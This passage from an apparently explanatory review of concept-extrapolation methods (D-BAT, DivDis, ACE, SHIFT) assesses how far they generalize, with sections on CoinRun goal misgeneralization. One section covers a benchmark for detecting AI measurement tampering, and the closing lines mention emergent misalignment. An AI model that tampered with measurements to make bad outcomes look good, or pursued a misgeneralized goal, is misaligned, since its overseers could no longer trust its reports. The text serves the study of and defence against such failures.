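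Armstrong's definition in *Concept Extrapolation* is broad enough to include the third sense. Benchmarks can only approximate that sense, because whoever writes the test has foreseen the situation it presents. They could come closer if one team designed the method and another designed the test, with no contact between them.

### A test with a third distribution

The second sense is easier to test. Researchers could train on labeled data from one distribution, form the candidates with unlabeled data from another, and measure accuracy on a third. Much of the method's advantage should remain if it has learned something general about the concept, but the advantage should disappear if it has only adapted to the unlabeled samples.

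Two reference points are needed to interpret the score. One is the accuracy $a_0$ of ordinary training without unlabeled data, and the other is the accuracy $a_{\text{target}}$ of the same method when its unlabeled samples do come from the test distribution. If $a_{\text{other}}$ is the accuracy with the substitute samples, the share of the gain that survives is

$$\frac{a_{\text{other}} - a_0}{a_{\text{target}} - a_0}$$

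Researchers would also have to choose among the candidates without labels from the test distribution, because choosing with those labels would itself be a form of adaptation.

Pagliardini and colleagues ran experiments close to this design. They left the test data unchanged and replaced D-BAT's unlabeled samples with images from outside the test distribution. For the digits joined to clothing, the labeled and test images show coats and dresses, while the substitutes show other clothing. For the digits joined to vehicles, the substitutes show frogs, cats and other things that are neither cars nor trucks. For Camelyon17, the tumor detection task, the substitutes come from a different hospital.

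| Dataset | Ordinary training | D-BAT, samples from the test distribution | D-BAT, substitute samples | Share of the gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% | 86% |
| Digits with vehicles | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% | 34% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% | 66% |

D-BAT beat ordinary training on all three even with samples that didn't come from the test distribution. This is the best evidence that such methods can extrapolate in the second sense. Accuracy was lower than with samples from the test distribution, by amounts ranging from about four percentage points on Camelyon17 to 15 on the vehicles.

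Two further datasets add little evidence. On handwritten digits in which color predicts the label, D-BAT scored 90.2% with samples from the test distribution and 90.1% with substitutes. But the experiment with substitutes used only five of the ten digits, which made the task easier, and the accuracy of ordinary training also rose from 12.3% to 27.1%. On Office-Home, a single D-BAT model trained with substitutes scored 51.7%, the same as ordinary training. Samples from the test distribution hardly helped either, so there was almost no gain for substitutes to reproduce.

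### Why unrelated images can help

Pagliardini and colleagues illustrate the idea with a crowned crane and a porcupine. The first model has learned to recognize the crane by a simple feature that the porcupine seems to share, presumably its spiky crown. The second model has to disagree with the first about the porcupine, so it can't use that feature and must find another, such as the beak or the red throat pouch. The porcupine needn't resemble anything in the test data, because it only has to reveal what the first model relies on.

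Pictures of frogs can work the same way. If the first model uses only the digit, it labels a zero above a frog "car" and a one above a frog "truck". The second model can't disagree with these labels if it uses the same digit rule, so training pushes it to use the other half of the image. It then learns to tell cars from trucks from the labeled images.

The second model could also disagree in an easier way, by learning to recognize animals and reversing the digit rule for them while keeping the ordinary rule for vehicles. It would fit every label, contradict the first model on every frog and have an agreement penalty near zero. A model that ignored the digit would do worse, because it would give a frog the same answer under either digit. At 50% confidence, its penalty would be about 0.69 per image. The model with the reversed rule would score 50% on the test images, since they all show vehicles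 and it would still follow the digit. This may be why accuracy fell to 58.0% on the vehicles. Reversing the rule would be harder to learn on the clothing images, where most of the gain remained, because other clothes look more like coats and dresses than frogs look like trucks.

Both artificial experiments are easier than a new deployment would be, for two reasons. First, Pagliardini and colleagues formed the hypotheses without the test distribution, but chose between them using validation labels much like the test labels. Second, the conflict is the same in the unlabeled and test images. Only the pictures change, since the digits are zeros and ones in both sets and the unintended feature is always the digit.

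A harder test would include a conflict that is absent from the unlabeled data. Suppose the expression, the word and a colored border all match in the labeled HappyFaces images. In the unlabeled images the word varies separately, but the border still matches the expression. In the test images the border varies too. The expression rule and the border rule give the same answers on every image the learner saw before the test, so only the network's own biases could favor one over the other. Unlabeled samples can prepare a learner for new examples of a conflict they contain, but they provide no evidence about one that first appears in the test.

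### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

D-BAT may generalize better beyond its unlabeled data when the aim is to detect unfamiliar inputs rather than classify them correctly. Pagliardini and colleagues trained sets of four models on five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. D-BAT's models also had to disagree on unlabeled images from the other five. They tested the models on images from CIFAR-100, a separate collection whose 100 categories were in neither the labeled nor the unlabeled data.

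A model should have low confidence on such images, since none of the five answers is likely to fit. An ordinary ensemble often gave its top answer a probability above 0.9, while most of D-BAT's probabilities were below 0.7. D-BAT was slightly less accurate on the familiar classes, at 91.2% compared with 92% for the ordinary ensemble.

This matters for safety because a system that can detect its own uncertainty can ask a person before acting. The new images were small photographs of everyday things, much like the unlabeled ones, so the result doesn't show that D-BAT would be uncertain about every kind of unfamiliar input.

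### Which hospital did DivDis see?

Lee and colleagues reported 90.4% accuracy for DivDis on Camelyon17, using an unlabeled set called "val_unlabeled". They call its images target data and compare DivDis with other methods that use unlabeled target data, so a reader could easily conclude that the images came from the test hospital.

DivDis's unlabeled images didn't come from the test hospital. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) assigns hospitals 1, 2 and 3 to the labeled training data, hospital 4 to validation and hospital 5 to testing. Hospitals 4 and 5 each have 600,030 unlabeled images, so the size of DivDis's unlabeled set doesn't show which hospital it came from. But the set is named as the validation set, and all the unlabeled validation images come from hospital 4. DivDis therefore formed its candidates with images from one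 new hospital and was tested on images from another, which makes the result better evidence of extrapolation than Lee and colleagues' description suggests.

The two hospitals do differ. *WILDS* (2020), the paper that introduced the benchmark, chose the test hospital because its images were the most visually distinct. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), an ordinary classifier scored 96.6% on new images from the training hospitals but 78.7% and 67.3% on those from the two held-out hospitals. The unlabeled and test images also differ in content, since about 95% of the unlabeled images are probably free of tumors, compared with half of the test images.

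But the shifts are probably similar in kind. All five hospitals are in the Netherlands, and all the images show lymph node tissue. The hospitals are known to differ in how they stain the tissue, which changes its color. Sagawa and colleagues raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 70.8% to 82.0% without any unlabeled data, by randomly altering the training images, including their colors. Images from hospital 4 could likewise teach a network to rely less on color, which would help at hospital 5. This would be useful transfer, but between fairly similar sets of images. Camelyon17 also has no known pair of perfectly correlated concepts, so the result doesn't show that DivDis separated two meanings of a label.

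The competing scores in the DivDis paper range from 67.7% to 86.7% and come from Sagawa and colleagues, who gave those methods unlabeled images from hospital 5. DivDis beat them without using such images. However, the paper leaves out the best method that Sagawa and colleagues tested, SwAV, which scored 91.4%. That differs from DivDis's score by one point, which is less than the variation between training runs for either method. SwAV learns from unlabeled images by assigning them to clusters, so the strongest competitor was a clustering method, as Holtman might have expected, but it also had access to images from the test hospital.

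The DivDis comparison has no score with hospital 5 images, so it can't show how much changing the hospital lowered the score. D-BAT has scores with and without those images, and its 4.3-point drop without them is the better estimate of how much samples from the test hospital help.

### A less encouraging result from wildlife cameras

The iWildCam task is to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras. Sagawa and colleagues had no unlabeled images from the test cameras and instead used 819,120 images from 3,215 other cameras. Ordinary training scored 32.2 on a measure that averages performance over species, and the six methods they tried all scored lower, between 27.9 and 32.1. When they also trained on the correct labels for the extra images, the score rose to 44.0, so the images contained useful information that the methods failed to extract without labels.

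The six methods don't train candidates to disagree, so the result isn't direct evidence about DivDis, D-BAT or ACE. It also doesn't prove that the methods failed because they lacked target images, since most of them also failed on datasets where they had such images. SwAV and one other method improved on ordinary training in Camelyon17 and a satellite image task, both of which had unlabeled images from the test distribution. Sagawa and colleagues used only one type of unlabeled data for each dataset, so they didn't measure how much worse the methods would do with other samples in place of target samples.

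The data for measuring it already exist. Six of the datasets that Sagawa and colleagues extended have separate unlabeled sets for validation and test conditions. In the satellite task, the labeled images are from before 2013, one unlabeled set covers 2013 to 2016, and the test images are from 2016 to 2018. Developers can collect data until they release a system, but not from the years when people will use it. Forming candidates with the 2013–2016 images and testing them on the later ones would reproduce that situation.

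## What happens when the learner is a game agent or a language model?

In the image experiments, researchers collected the unlabeled samples before training. A game agent has to collect its own by moving through the game, so its behavior determines which samples it gets. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried ACE in this setting in *CoinRun*. As far as they knew, they were the first to apply a method of this kind to reinforcement learning.

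### The CoinRun experiment

In CoinRun's training levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so a reward function for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end fit equally well. The test levels place the coin at random, so the two reward functions differ there. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a general proof that this kind of ambiguity may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal outside training.

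Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 training levels. The ACE agent went through these stages:

1. It learned from the training levels which situations brought a reward. It worked from the last two screen images, because a single image doesn't show momentum, with a gray bar to mark the action taken.
2. It explored 50 test levels, moving mainly right, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each. It received no reward there.
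3. ACE compared these images with the training data and formed two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end.
4. A person saw one high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the one that showed the intended goal.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the test levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

A "prudent" version skipped the human answer and aimed for the average of the two candidates. The baseline was a simple program that always moves or jumps right. Armstrong and colleagues ran the agents on 50,000 test levels:

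| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over the baseline, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Always-right baseline | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE with one human answer | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The baseline scores above 50% because the coin often lies on the way to the right-hand end of the level. The standard agent scores slightly higher, probably because it avoids monsters and lava, so its score isn't evidence that it learned to seek the coin. With 50,000 levels, random sampling of levels accounts for only a few tenths of a percentage point. Variation between training runs could matter more, but the paper gives a single figure for each agent.

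Armstrong and colleagues write that ACE uses no new reward information in the new environment. This is true of the prudent agent, but the best agent got one human answer. That answer is a small amount of information, but it supplied what the training levels lacked.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from having the right goal, because the ACE agent practiced for 100,000 steps in the test levels and the standard agent didn't. But those steps equal only 0.05% of the standard agent's training, and the test levels have the same obstacles as the training levels, so practice alone probably doesn't explain a gain of more than 12 points.

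A proper control would be a standard agent that practiced for the same 100,000 steps in the same levels and was rewarded for reaching the right-hand end. The ACE agent also trained in two stages with different rewards, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* notes that researchers know comparatively little about how such sequences of training affect an agent's behavior in new environments.

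The agents' behavior is better evidence than the scores. In one level, the standard agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. Practice at moving right wouldn't teach an agent to turn back. In another level, with monsters near the coin, the standard agent stayed on the left and the ACE agent went straight to the coin. These are selected examples, but they suggest that the new goal accounts for at least part of the gain.

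The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues didn't test an agent trained on the test levels with the true reward, so it isn't clear whether these misses came from an imperfect goal or from levels that are hard to finish.

The unlabeled images and the extra practice all came from the test levels, so the experiment shows the agent adapting to an environment it had already entered. The experiment included no third environment for checking whether the goal carries over.

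### Collecting samples by acting

For a game agent, the mix rate depends on where the agent goes as well as on the environment. A CoinRun level can last 1,000 steps, but the ACE agent saved images from only the first 50. Because it moved mainly right, it passed coins in unusual places. If it had stood still, it would have saved 2,500 nearly identical images of the left-hand end of the level, which might have given it no information about the coin.

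The 2,500 images also show at most 50 different coin positions, since all 50 images from a level share one position. If the coin had been out of place in only 1% of levels, there would have been a 61% chance that it was in its usual place in all 50 explored levels. Random placement avoided this problem by moving the coin in almost every level.

Two candidates may not be enough, either. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues let their CoinRun agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The part of the agent that chooses actions took it through the wall all 114 times it got there, but the part that estimates future reward gave its highest value to touching the wall. "Move right" and "reach the wall" are therefore different goals that both fit the training levels. Ordinary test levels can't separate them because the walls are solid. Failing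 to separate them did no harm in the ACE experiment, where the developers wanted the coin, but it would have mattered if they had wanted the agent to stop at the wall.

Exploration in CoinRun is also safe, because an agent that falls into lava just loses the level and starts another. In a more dangerous setting, the agent would have to explore before it knew its goal, and therefore before it knew which outcomes to avoid. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, observe that most learning algorithms with formal performance guarantees essentially try every possible behavior, which is a problem if some errors are permanent.

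They proved that an agent can avoid this if it can ask a mentor for help and apply what it learns to similar situations. Its total regret (the reward it misses) and its number of questions both grow more slowly than time, so both per-step averages fall toward zero. The agent can then collect samples safely, but only because the mentor already knows what to do in the new situations.

In *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), the learner has no mentor but can decline to act. Declining earns nothing, while acting earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. The proposed algorithm learns by acting only where it can guarantee that a mistake wouldn't be catastrophic, which essentially means on inputs that aren't too unfamiliar. It therefore gets no feedback on the strangest inputs, where it would most need to extend its concepts. It still sees those inputs, because in this model they arrive whether or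 not the learner acts, whereas a CoinRun agent that stands still sees nothing new.

### Varying the training levels

Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by moving the coin during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent then generalized to coins anywhere in a level. This is extrapolation in a fuller sense than in the ACE result, because the agent had never seen a coin in the left-hand part of a level.

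In both experiments, though, the agent received a reward for reaching the displaced coins, so the training data did favor the coin over the right-hand end. The developers also had to know to vary the coin's position. The amount of variety needed also differs between games. In a maze where the agent looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese in a region around one corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

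*Minimax-regret training* is a way of finding the useful levels automatically. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study it in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. The regret of a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) in a level $\theta$ is the gap between its expected return and the best possible one:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

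Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels, in which the true goal and a stand-in require different behavior. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the stand-in loses at most 1 in each of these levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Training never reaches the exact optimum, and if it stops within some distance $\varepsilon$ of it, where $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, it can end with the policy that pursues the stand-in.

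Minimax-regret training adds an adversary that picks the levels where the policy has the most regret. If the policy pursues the stand-in, the adversary picks distinguishing levels, however rare they were originally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any deployment distribution over the same possible levels.

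They tested the idea in three maze games, with the share of distinguishing levels running from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third. In a game where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked at lower shares. The most advanced method worked in all three games even at 0.001%, or one level in 100,000.

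That method had an unrealistic advantage because a separate program calculated the best possible score for every level. Without those scores, the methods estimated regret from the best score seen so far. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, these estimates were so misleading that ordinary training did better than the more advanced of the two regret-based methods. When the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, regret-based training worked only if it could create them by editing other levels.

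The levels came from a generator the researchers wrote, not from a deployed system, and the guarantee covers only levels it can produce. The method also needs a reliable reward in every distinguishing level, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. This is a large assumption, because such a reward already identifies the goal the developers intended, and ACE has to form its candidates without it. Minimax-regret training is therefore a good way to find rare conflicts, but only those the developers know how to judge.

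### Asking for help

An agent could instead hand over control whenever it is unsure. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* with a CoinRun agent that had learned to go right. They trained a second agent on the test levels to act as the helper. Some versions asked for help when the first agent was unsure of its next action, and others when the game looked unusual compared with training. For these versions, they set the thresholds for asking using training levels, without any test samples.

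Help always improved the score, but agents that asked for it when they were uncertain about which action to take mostly did so after reaching the right-hand wall, and rarely when they met the coin. Asking at random moments worked better, and about as well as asking when the game looked unusual.

For comparison, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. Both did far better than the other versions, and better than the helper playing alone. One took the screen as input and asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other took only the first agent's internal features as input, and it asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%). It seemed to ask near ledges, where coins often were.

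Trinh and colleagues suggest that the first agent's features don't represent the coin at all. If so, a method that built its candidates from those features couldn't produce one for the coin, no matter how many unlabeled test images it had. The ACE agent avoided this by learning its reward functions directly from the screen images.

The two trained programs show how much access to the test environment can help, though they had rewards there as well as images. Trinh and colleagues call such access unrealistic for most applications. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) ruled it out in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, a larger comparison of 23 methods in 19 environments. Their agent trained without a helper or test tasks. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a program trained under the test conditions.

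Even here, the researchers used some information about the test. Danesh and colleagues chose among the trained policies by simulating the test on training tasks, with a deliberately weakened agent as the struggling one and the original agent as the helper. To decide how much to weaken the agent, they had to know how well the original agent scored on the test tasks. They call this a minimal assumption because, they argue, nobody could predict test performance without knowing something about how the test differs from training.

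### Detecting measurement tampering

With language models, people often can't check the outcome directly, so developers rely on measurements, such as whether a program passes its tests. A system trained to produce good measurements might learn to tamper with them, so that they look good even when the outcome is bad. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for testing ways to detect this.

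Each dataset has a trusted set of simple cases, in which the measurements always match the outcome, and an untrusted set of harder ones, in which they sometimes don't. A case whose measurements are all good is a *real positive* if the outcome is also good and a *fake positive* if it is bad. These terms describe the cases, not a detector's mistakes. Roger and colleagues created the mismatches by hand instead of training an AI system to tamper.

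In the trusted set, good measurements have a complete spurious correlation with good outcomes, and the fake positives are the cross-type inputs. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis on two of the datasets in 2025. "Diamond in a Vault" consists of short computer programs that may remove a diamond from a vault. "Generated Stories" consists of stories about an AI system with a profit target. GPT-4 judged both what an auditor would find in each story and whether the system really met the target.

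The trusted cases served as the labeled data and the untrusted cases as the unlabeled data. Daniels and colleagues say that about 10% of the untrusted cases were fake positives. The share was exactly 10% for the vault programs, but Roger and colleagues' numbers imply nearly 15% for the stories. ACE's lower bound of 0.1 was therefore true for both datasets.

Unlike in HappyFaces, ACE did not need a human label here to tell which head predicted the outcome and which predicted the measurements. It relied instead on knowing that tampering in these datasets never makes a good outcome look bad. ACE could therefore require the heads to disagree in one direction only, and the head that answered "bad" when they disagreed had to be the one for the outcome.

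The score was AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the chest X-ray experiment. It is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. With ten of each, there are 100 pairs, and a detector that ranks 95 of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.95. AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so the developers would still have to choose one.

The best method on both datasets looked for signs of failed tampering, meaning untrusted cases where some measurements are good and others bad. It scored 0.985 on the vault programs and 0.961 on the stories. ACE scored within 0.01 of it on the vault programs and lower on the stories, though still well above two simple baselines there. DivDis also beat the baselines on both datasets but scored lower than ACE, especially on the stories.

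ACE did this without using the untrusted measurements, which the best method needs. Daniels and colleagues argue that ACE could therefore be useful against a system skilled enough never to leave traces of failed tampering. The argument is reasonable, but the benchmark starts from a language model that has already learned to predict the measurements in both sets, so the untrusted measurements may have influenced the features that ACE builds on.

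The unlabeled cases also came from the same distribution as the test cases, apart from the proportions. Roger and colleagues made eight versions of the vault dataset, each leaving out a random quarter of the harder kinds of action. They left these out of the whole dataset, so every kind of action in the test also appears in the unlabeled data. Removing some kinds from the unlabeled data alone would show whether ACE can detect a form of tampering it wasn't trained on.

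### Unlabeled target data against easy labeled data

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows program, compared learning from unlabeled examples of a task with learning from labeled examples of an easier one. It mostly used *probes*, simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input. The unsupervised probes learned from unlabeled examples of the task itself. One well-known type looks for a pattern that gives confident, opposite scores to "yes" and "no" as answers to the same question. The other probes learned from labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, without any examples from the task.

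One task was to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. Nearly all sequences in a realistic collection would be safe, so Canavan and colleagues used training sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. With the larger of two language models, the probe trained on number comparisons reached an AUROC of 0.87. No other method got above 0.75 when the training set was 99% or 100% safe.

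Here, labels from an unrelated easy task helped more than unlabeled samples from the target, even though the researchers gave the unsupervised probes some help by using the correct labels to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true". But the result depends on the language model. With the smaller one, the probe trained on number comparisons scored only 0.67, while an unsupervised probe could reach 0.75 if half of its training examples were malicious.

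Canavan and colleagues also trained probes on easy labels and unlabeled target samples together, the same access ACE has. They report that no other method passed 0.75 on the skewed sets, so adding the unlabeled samples seems to have made the larger model's probe worse. None of these methods trains candidates to disagree, so the study isn't a direct test of ACE, DivDis or D-BAT. It does show that samples from the right distribution can do harm when they contain too few of the cases that matter.

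Skewed data weren't always harmful. On school math problems, unsupervised probes trained only on incorrect solutions did as well as or better than those trained on a balanced set, but those trained only on correct solutions did significantly worse.

Balanced data didn't guarantee success, either. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the study, reports that unsupervised methods did poorly on the command sequences even when half were malicious, partly because of prominent but irrelevant features such as length. Another test used political statements whose accuracy was unrelated to their political leaning. When asked which statements were true, nearly all the methods, including the probe trained on number comparisons, gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The exception was a method that combined many unsupervised probes,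 but it didn't do reliably well on other tasks.

The methods were also about as confident on questions about political values, which have no factual answer, as on math problems. A system that asks for help only when it is unsure would therefore often fail to ask about such questions. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures like these could go unnoticed in use, because people use unsupervised methods when they have no correct answers to check against.

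## Can a method do without samples collected before deployment?

Developers who have no samples from the deployment distribution still need to find out which features can vary separately. They could generate artificial inputs, train classifiers to differ using labeled data alone, edit the concepts inside a trained model, broaden the training data, or let the system keep learning after deployment. Each approach replaces the missing samples with an assumption about the network or the new situation.

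### Made-up inputs

Pagliardini and colleagues tried artificial inputs for D-BAT on a toy problem with points in a plane. For each training point $x$, their program searched nearby for a change $\delta$ that would make the two models agree as little as possible:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| < \epsilon} A_{x+\delta}(h_1,h_2)$$

Here $A$ is D-BAT's agreement penalty and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. The altered points replaced unlabeled samples, and the second model learned a boundary that ordinary training had missed.

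Pagliardini and colleagues report that this fails for deep networks with complex inputs such as images. A pixel change too slight for a person to notice can reverse a network's answer. The program can usually find such a change, and the models then disagree without having separated any meaningful features. For example, they might disagree about an image of a smiling face marked HAPPY that differs from the original only by a little noise.

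A *diffusion model* can make larger changes. It learns to remove noise from images and can then generate new ones by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues use one in their DiffDiv method, described in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023). They trained the diffusion model on images with complete spurious correlations, generated 3,000 new images, and trained 100 classifiers to fit the labeled images and disagree on the generated ones.

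In one dataset, the color, shape, size and orientation of simple figures all predicted the label. The diffusion model generated hearts in colors that no heart had in its training data. A perfect diffusion model would never do this, because it would reproduce the training distribution exactly, and the mix rate there is zero. DiffDiv therefore relies on the model's errors, and the useful ones occur at an intermediate stage of training. Earlier images contain many new combinations but don't look like the real data, while later images look right but repeat the old combinations.

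It isn't clear why a useful stage exists. Scimeca and colleagues cite evidence that diffusion models can represent features separately and have strong biases of their own. A plausible explanation is that the model learns to draw hearts and to use green before it learns that the two never go together.

The timing of the useful stage also varies widely, from roughly 10 to 100 passes through the data for the colored figures to 450 to 800 for the UTKFace face dataset and 1,000 to 1,200 for CelebA. Scimeca and colleagues suggest stopping where the classifiers' diversity is high and their accuracy on ordinary images has fallen least. Developers can check both without target samples.

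Without a disagreement loss, all 100 classifiers used the easiest feature (the shortcut). The table shows the largest share of classifiers that switched to another feature under any of five disagreement losses.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Switched, with generated images | Switched, with real images in which the features vary separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored figures | Color | 11% | 16% |
| UTKFace | Ethnicity | 23% | 38% |
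| CelebA | Pale skin | 9% | 14% |

Generated images had over half the effect of real ones, but neither effect was large. A classifier counted as having switched if it did better on some other feature than on the shortcut, even if it did badly on both. Accuracy on the other features rose by 8.2% at most. The loss that gave the 9% result on CelebA also lowered accuracy on images like the training data from 85.7% to 65.0%. The loss adapted from DivDis did not move any classifier away from pale skin, even with real images.

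To choose the weight on disagreement in their experiments, Scimeca and colleagues still used real images in which the features varied separately. A developer without such images would have to guess the weight.

DiffDiv assumes that the new situation recombines features found in the training data. A diffusion model trained on the labeled HappyFaces images might generate a smiling face marked SAD, because those images include smiling faces and the word SAD. It would be unlikely to generate a colored border if no training image had one.

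### Diversity from the labeled data alone

A developer could also require the classifiers to reach their answers on the labeled images in different ways, even though the answers have to match. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) compares the classifiers' *input gradients*, which measure how much a classifier's score would change if each part of its input changed slightly. The gradient should be large around the mouth for an emotion detector and around the word for a classifier that reads text.

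The classifiers usually share a network that first turns each image into a list of numbers $h$. For two classifiers $g_1$ and $g_2$, the penalty is

$$\delta_{g_1,g_2}(h) = \nabla_h g_1^\star(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_2^\star(h)$$

where $g^\star$ is the score of the classifier's top answer. The product is large if both depend on the same parts of $h$ in the same way, and zero if they depend on entirely different parts. Training adds this penalty, for every pair of classifiers and every labeled image, to the usual classification loss.

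A short approximation shows why this should affect answers to new images. Near a training image $h^{tr}$, a classifier's output is roughly

$$g(h) \approx g(h^{tr}) + (h - h^{tr}) \cdot \nabla_h g^\star(h^{tr})$$

All the classifiers fit the labels, so the first term is about the same for each. Their gradients differ, so their answers differ more as $h$ moves away from the training image. But the approximation holds only near the training image, and a cross-type image may be far from it.

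Teney and colleagues tested the method on the collages of four small images that Lee and colleagues later used for DivDis. Thirty-two ordinary networks all relied on the handwritten digit and did no better than chance on the other three parts. With the gradient penalty and 96 models, the best accuracy was 84.7% on house numbers, 71.7% on clothing and 61.7% on photographs. All three exceed the figures for DivDis with four heads, even though DivDis had unlabeled collages in which the parts varied separately.

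The gains on more natural images were smaller. In one task, the classifier had to recognize activities in new places, such as ice climbing after training on pictures of rock climbing. The best of 64 models improved from 64.9% to 67.1%. On PACS, which tests whether object recognition carries over between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the best model improved from 82.9% to 84.2% on average. Teney and colleagues identified the best model by its test accuracy, so these figures show the results of a perfect choice of model.

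Other teams had less success with the method. When Lee and colleagues ran it on Waterbirds-CC, worst-group accuracy was 33.4%, slightly below the 34.8% of an ordinary ensemble and far below the 82.4% of DivDis. When they doubled the width and height of the collages, the method with 16 models fell to about chance on everything except the digits, while DivDis with four heads still reached 73.0% on house numbers. Pagliardini and colleagues found that pairs of classifiers trained this way either lost accuracy on ordinary images or barely learned the second feature.

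The Waterbirds-CC test and the Pagliardini test each used only two classifiers, whereas Teney and colleagues used between eight and 96. More classifiers might have helped. But Pagliardini and colleagues point to a more basic problem. Classifiers' gradients can differ in many ways even when the classifiers use the same information. In HappyFaces, one classifier could use the first letter of the word and another the last. Their gradients would have almost nothing in common, even though both classifiers would rely on the word. A large image allows more differences of this kind, which may be why the method failed on the larger collages.

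The shared network can also discard a feature before it reaches the classifiers, and no penalty on the classifiers can recover it. Teney and colleagues have no guarantee that the collection will include a good classifier. They also stress that their method only postpones the need for outside information. Someone still has to choose a model, for example by using a few labels from the new setting or by inspecting which parts of the image each model uses.

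### Editing the concepts inside a model

Inspection can also happen earlier and change what a classifier learns. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduces a method called SHIFT and tests it on a task with the same structure as HappyFaces. The labeled data are short biographies of male professors and female nurses. A classifier that labels them all correctly could be using either profession or gender, and the developers want it to use profession.

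The classifier uses the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model. SHIFT analyzes that activity with *sparse autoencoders*, additional networks that break it down into many features, few of which are active at once. The procedure has four steps:

1. A program finds the features that most affect the classifier's answers. In the test there were 67.
2. A person looks at the pieces of text that activate each feature and judges whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women.
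3. The program switches the irrelevant features off.
4. If necessary, the classifier trains again on the same labeled data with those features still off.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Worst-group accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After switching features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
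| After training again | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced, correctly labeled data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT's final classifier is nearly as good as one trained on biographies from the target distribution, though SHIFT used none of these, labeled or unlabeled. It did use a large collection of general text to interpret the features.

This doesn't contradict the argument about the two HappyFaces developers, because a person supplied the missing information. Someone who wanted to classify gender would have switched off a different set of features. The person who supplied the information didn't have to think of gender beforehand, only to recognize it in the list.

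SHIFT requires the model to represent the unintended feature separately, in a form people can understand. When the researchers tried individual neurons instead, they could interpret almost none of them. Anything the autoencoders miss stays in the classifier. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) found that a similar procedure worked on the larger Gemma-2-2B, with a language model judging the features in place of a person. But *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) warns that sparse autoencoders often fail on data from outside the training distribution.

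Developers can also edit a language model while fine-tuning it, or training it further on a narrow task. Fine-tuning may change the model's behavior far outside that task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. The same year, Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, in which developers find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to an unwanted concept and remove it throughout fine-tuning, so the model can't learn to rely on it.

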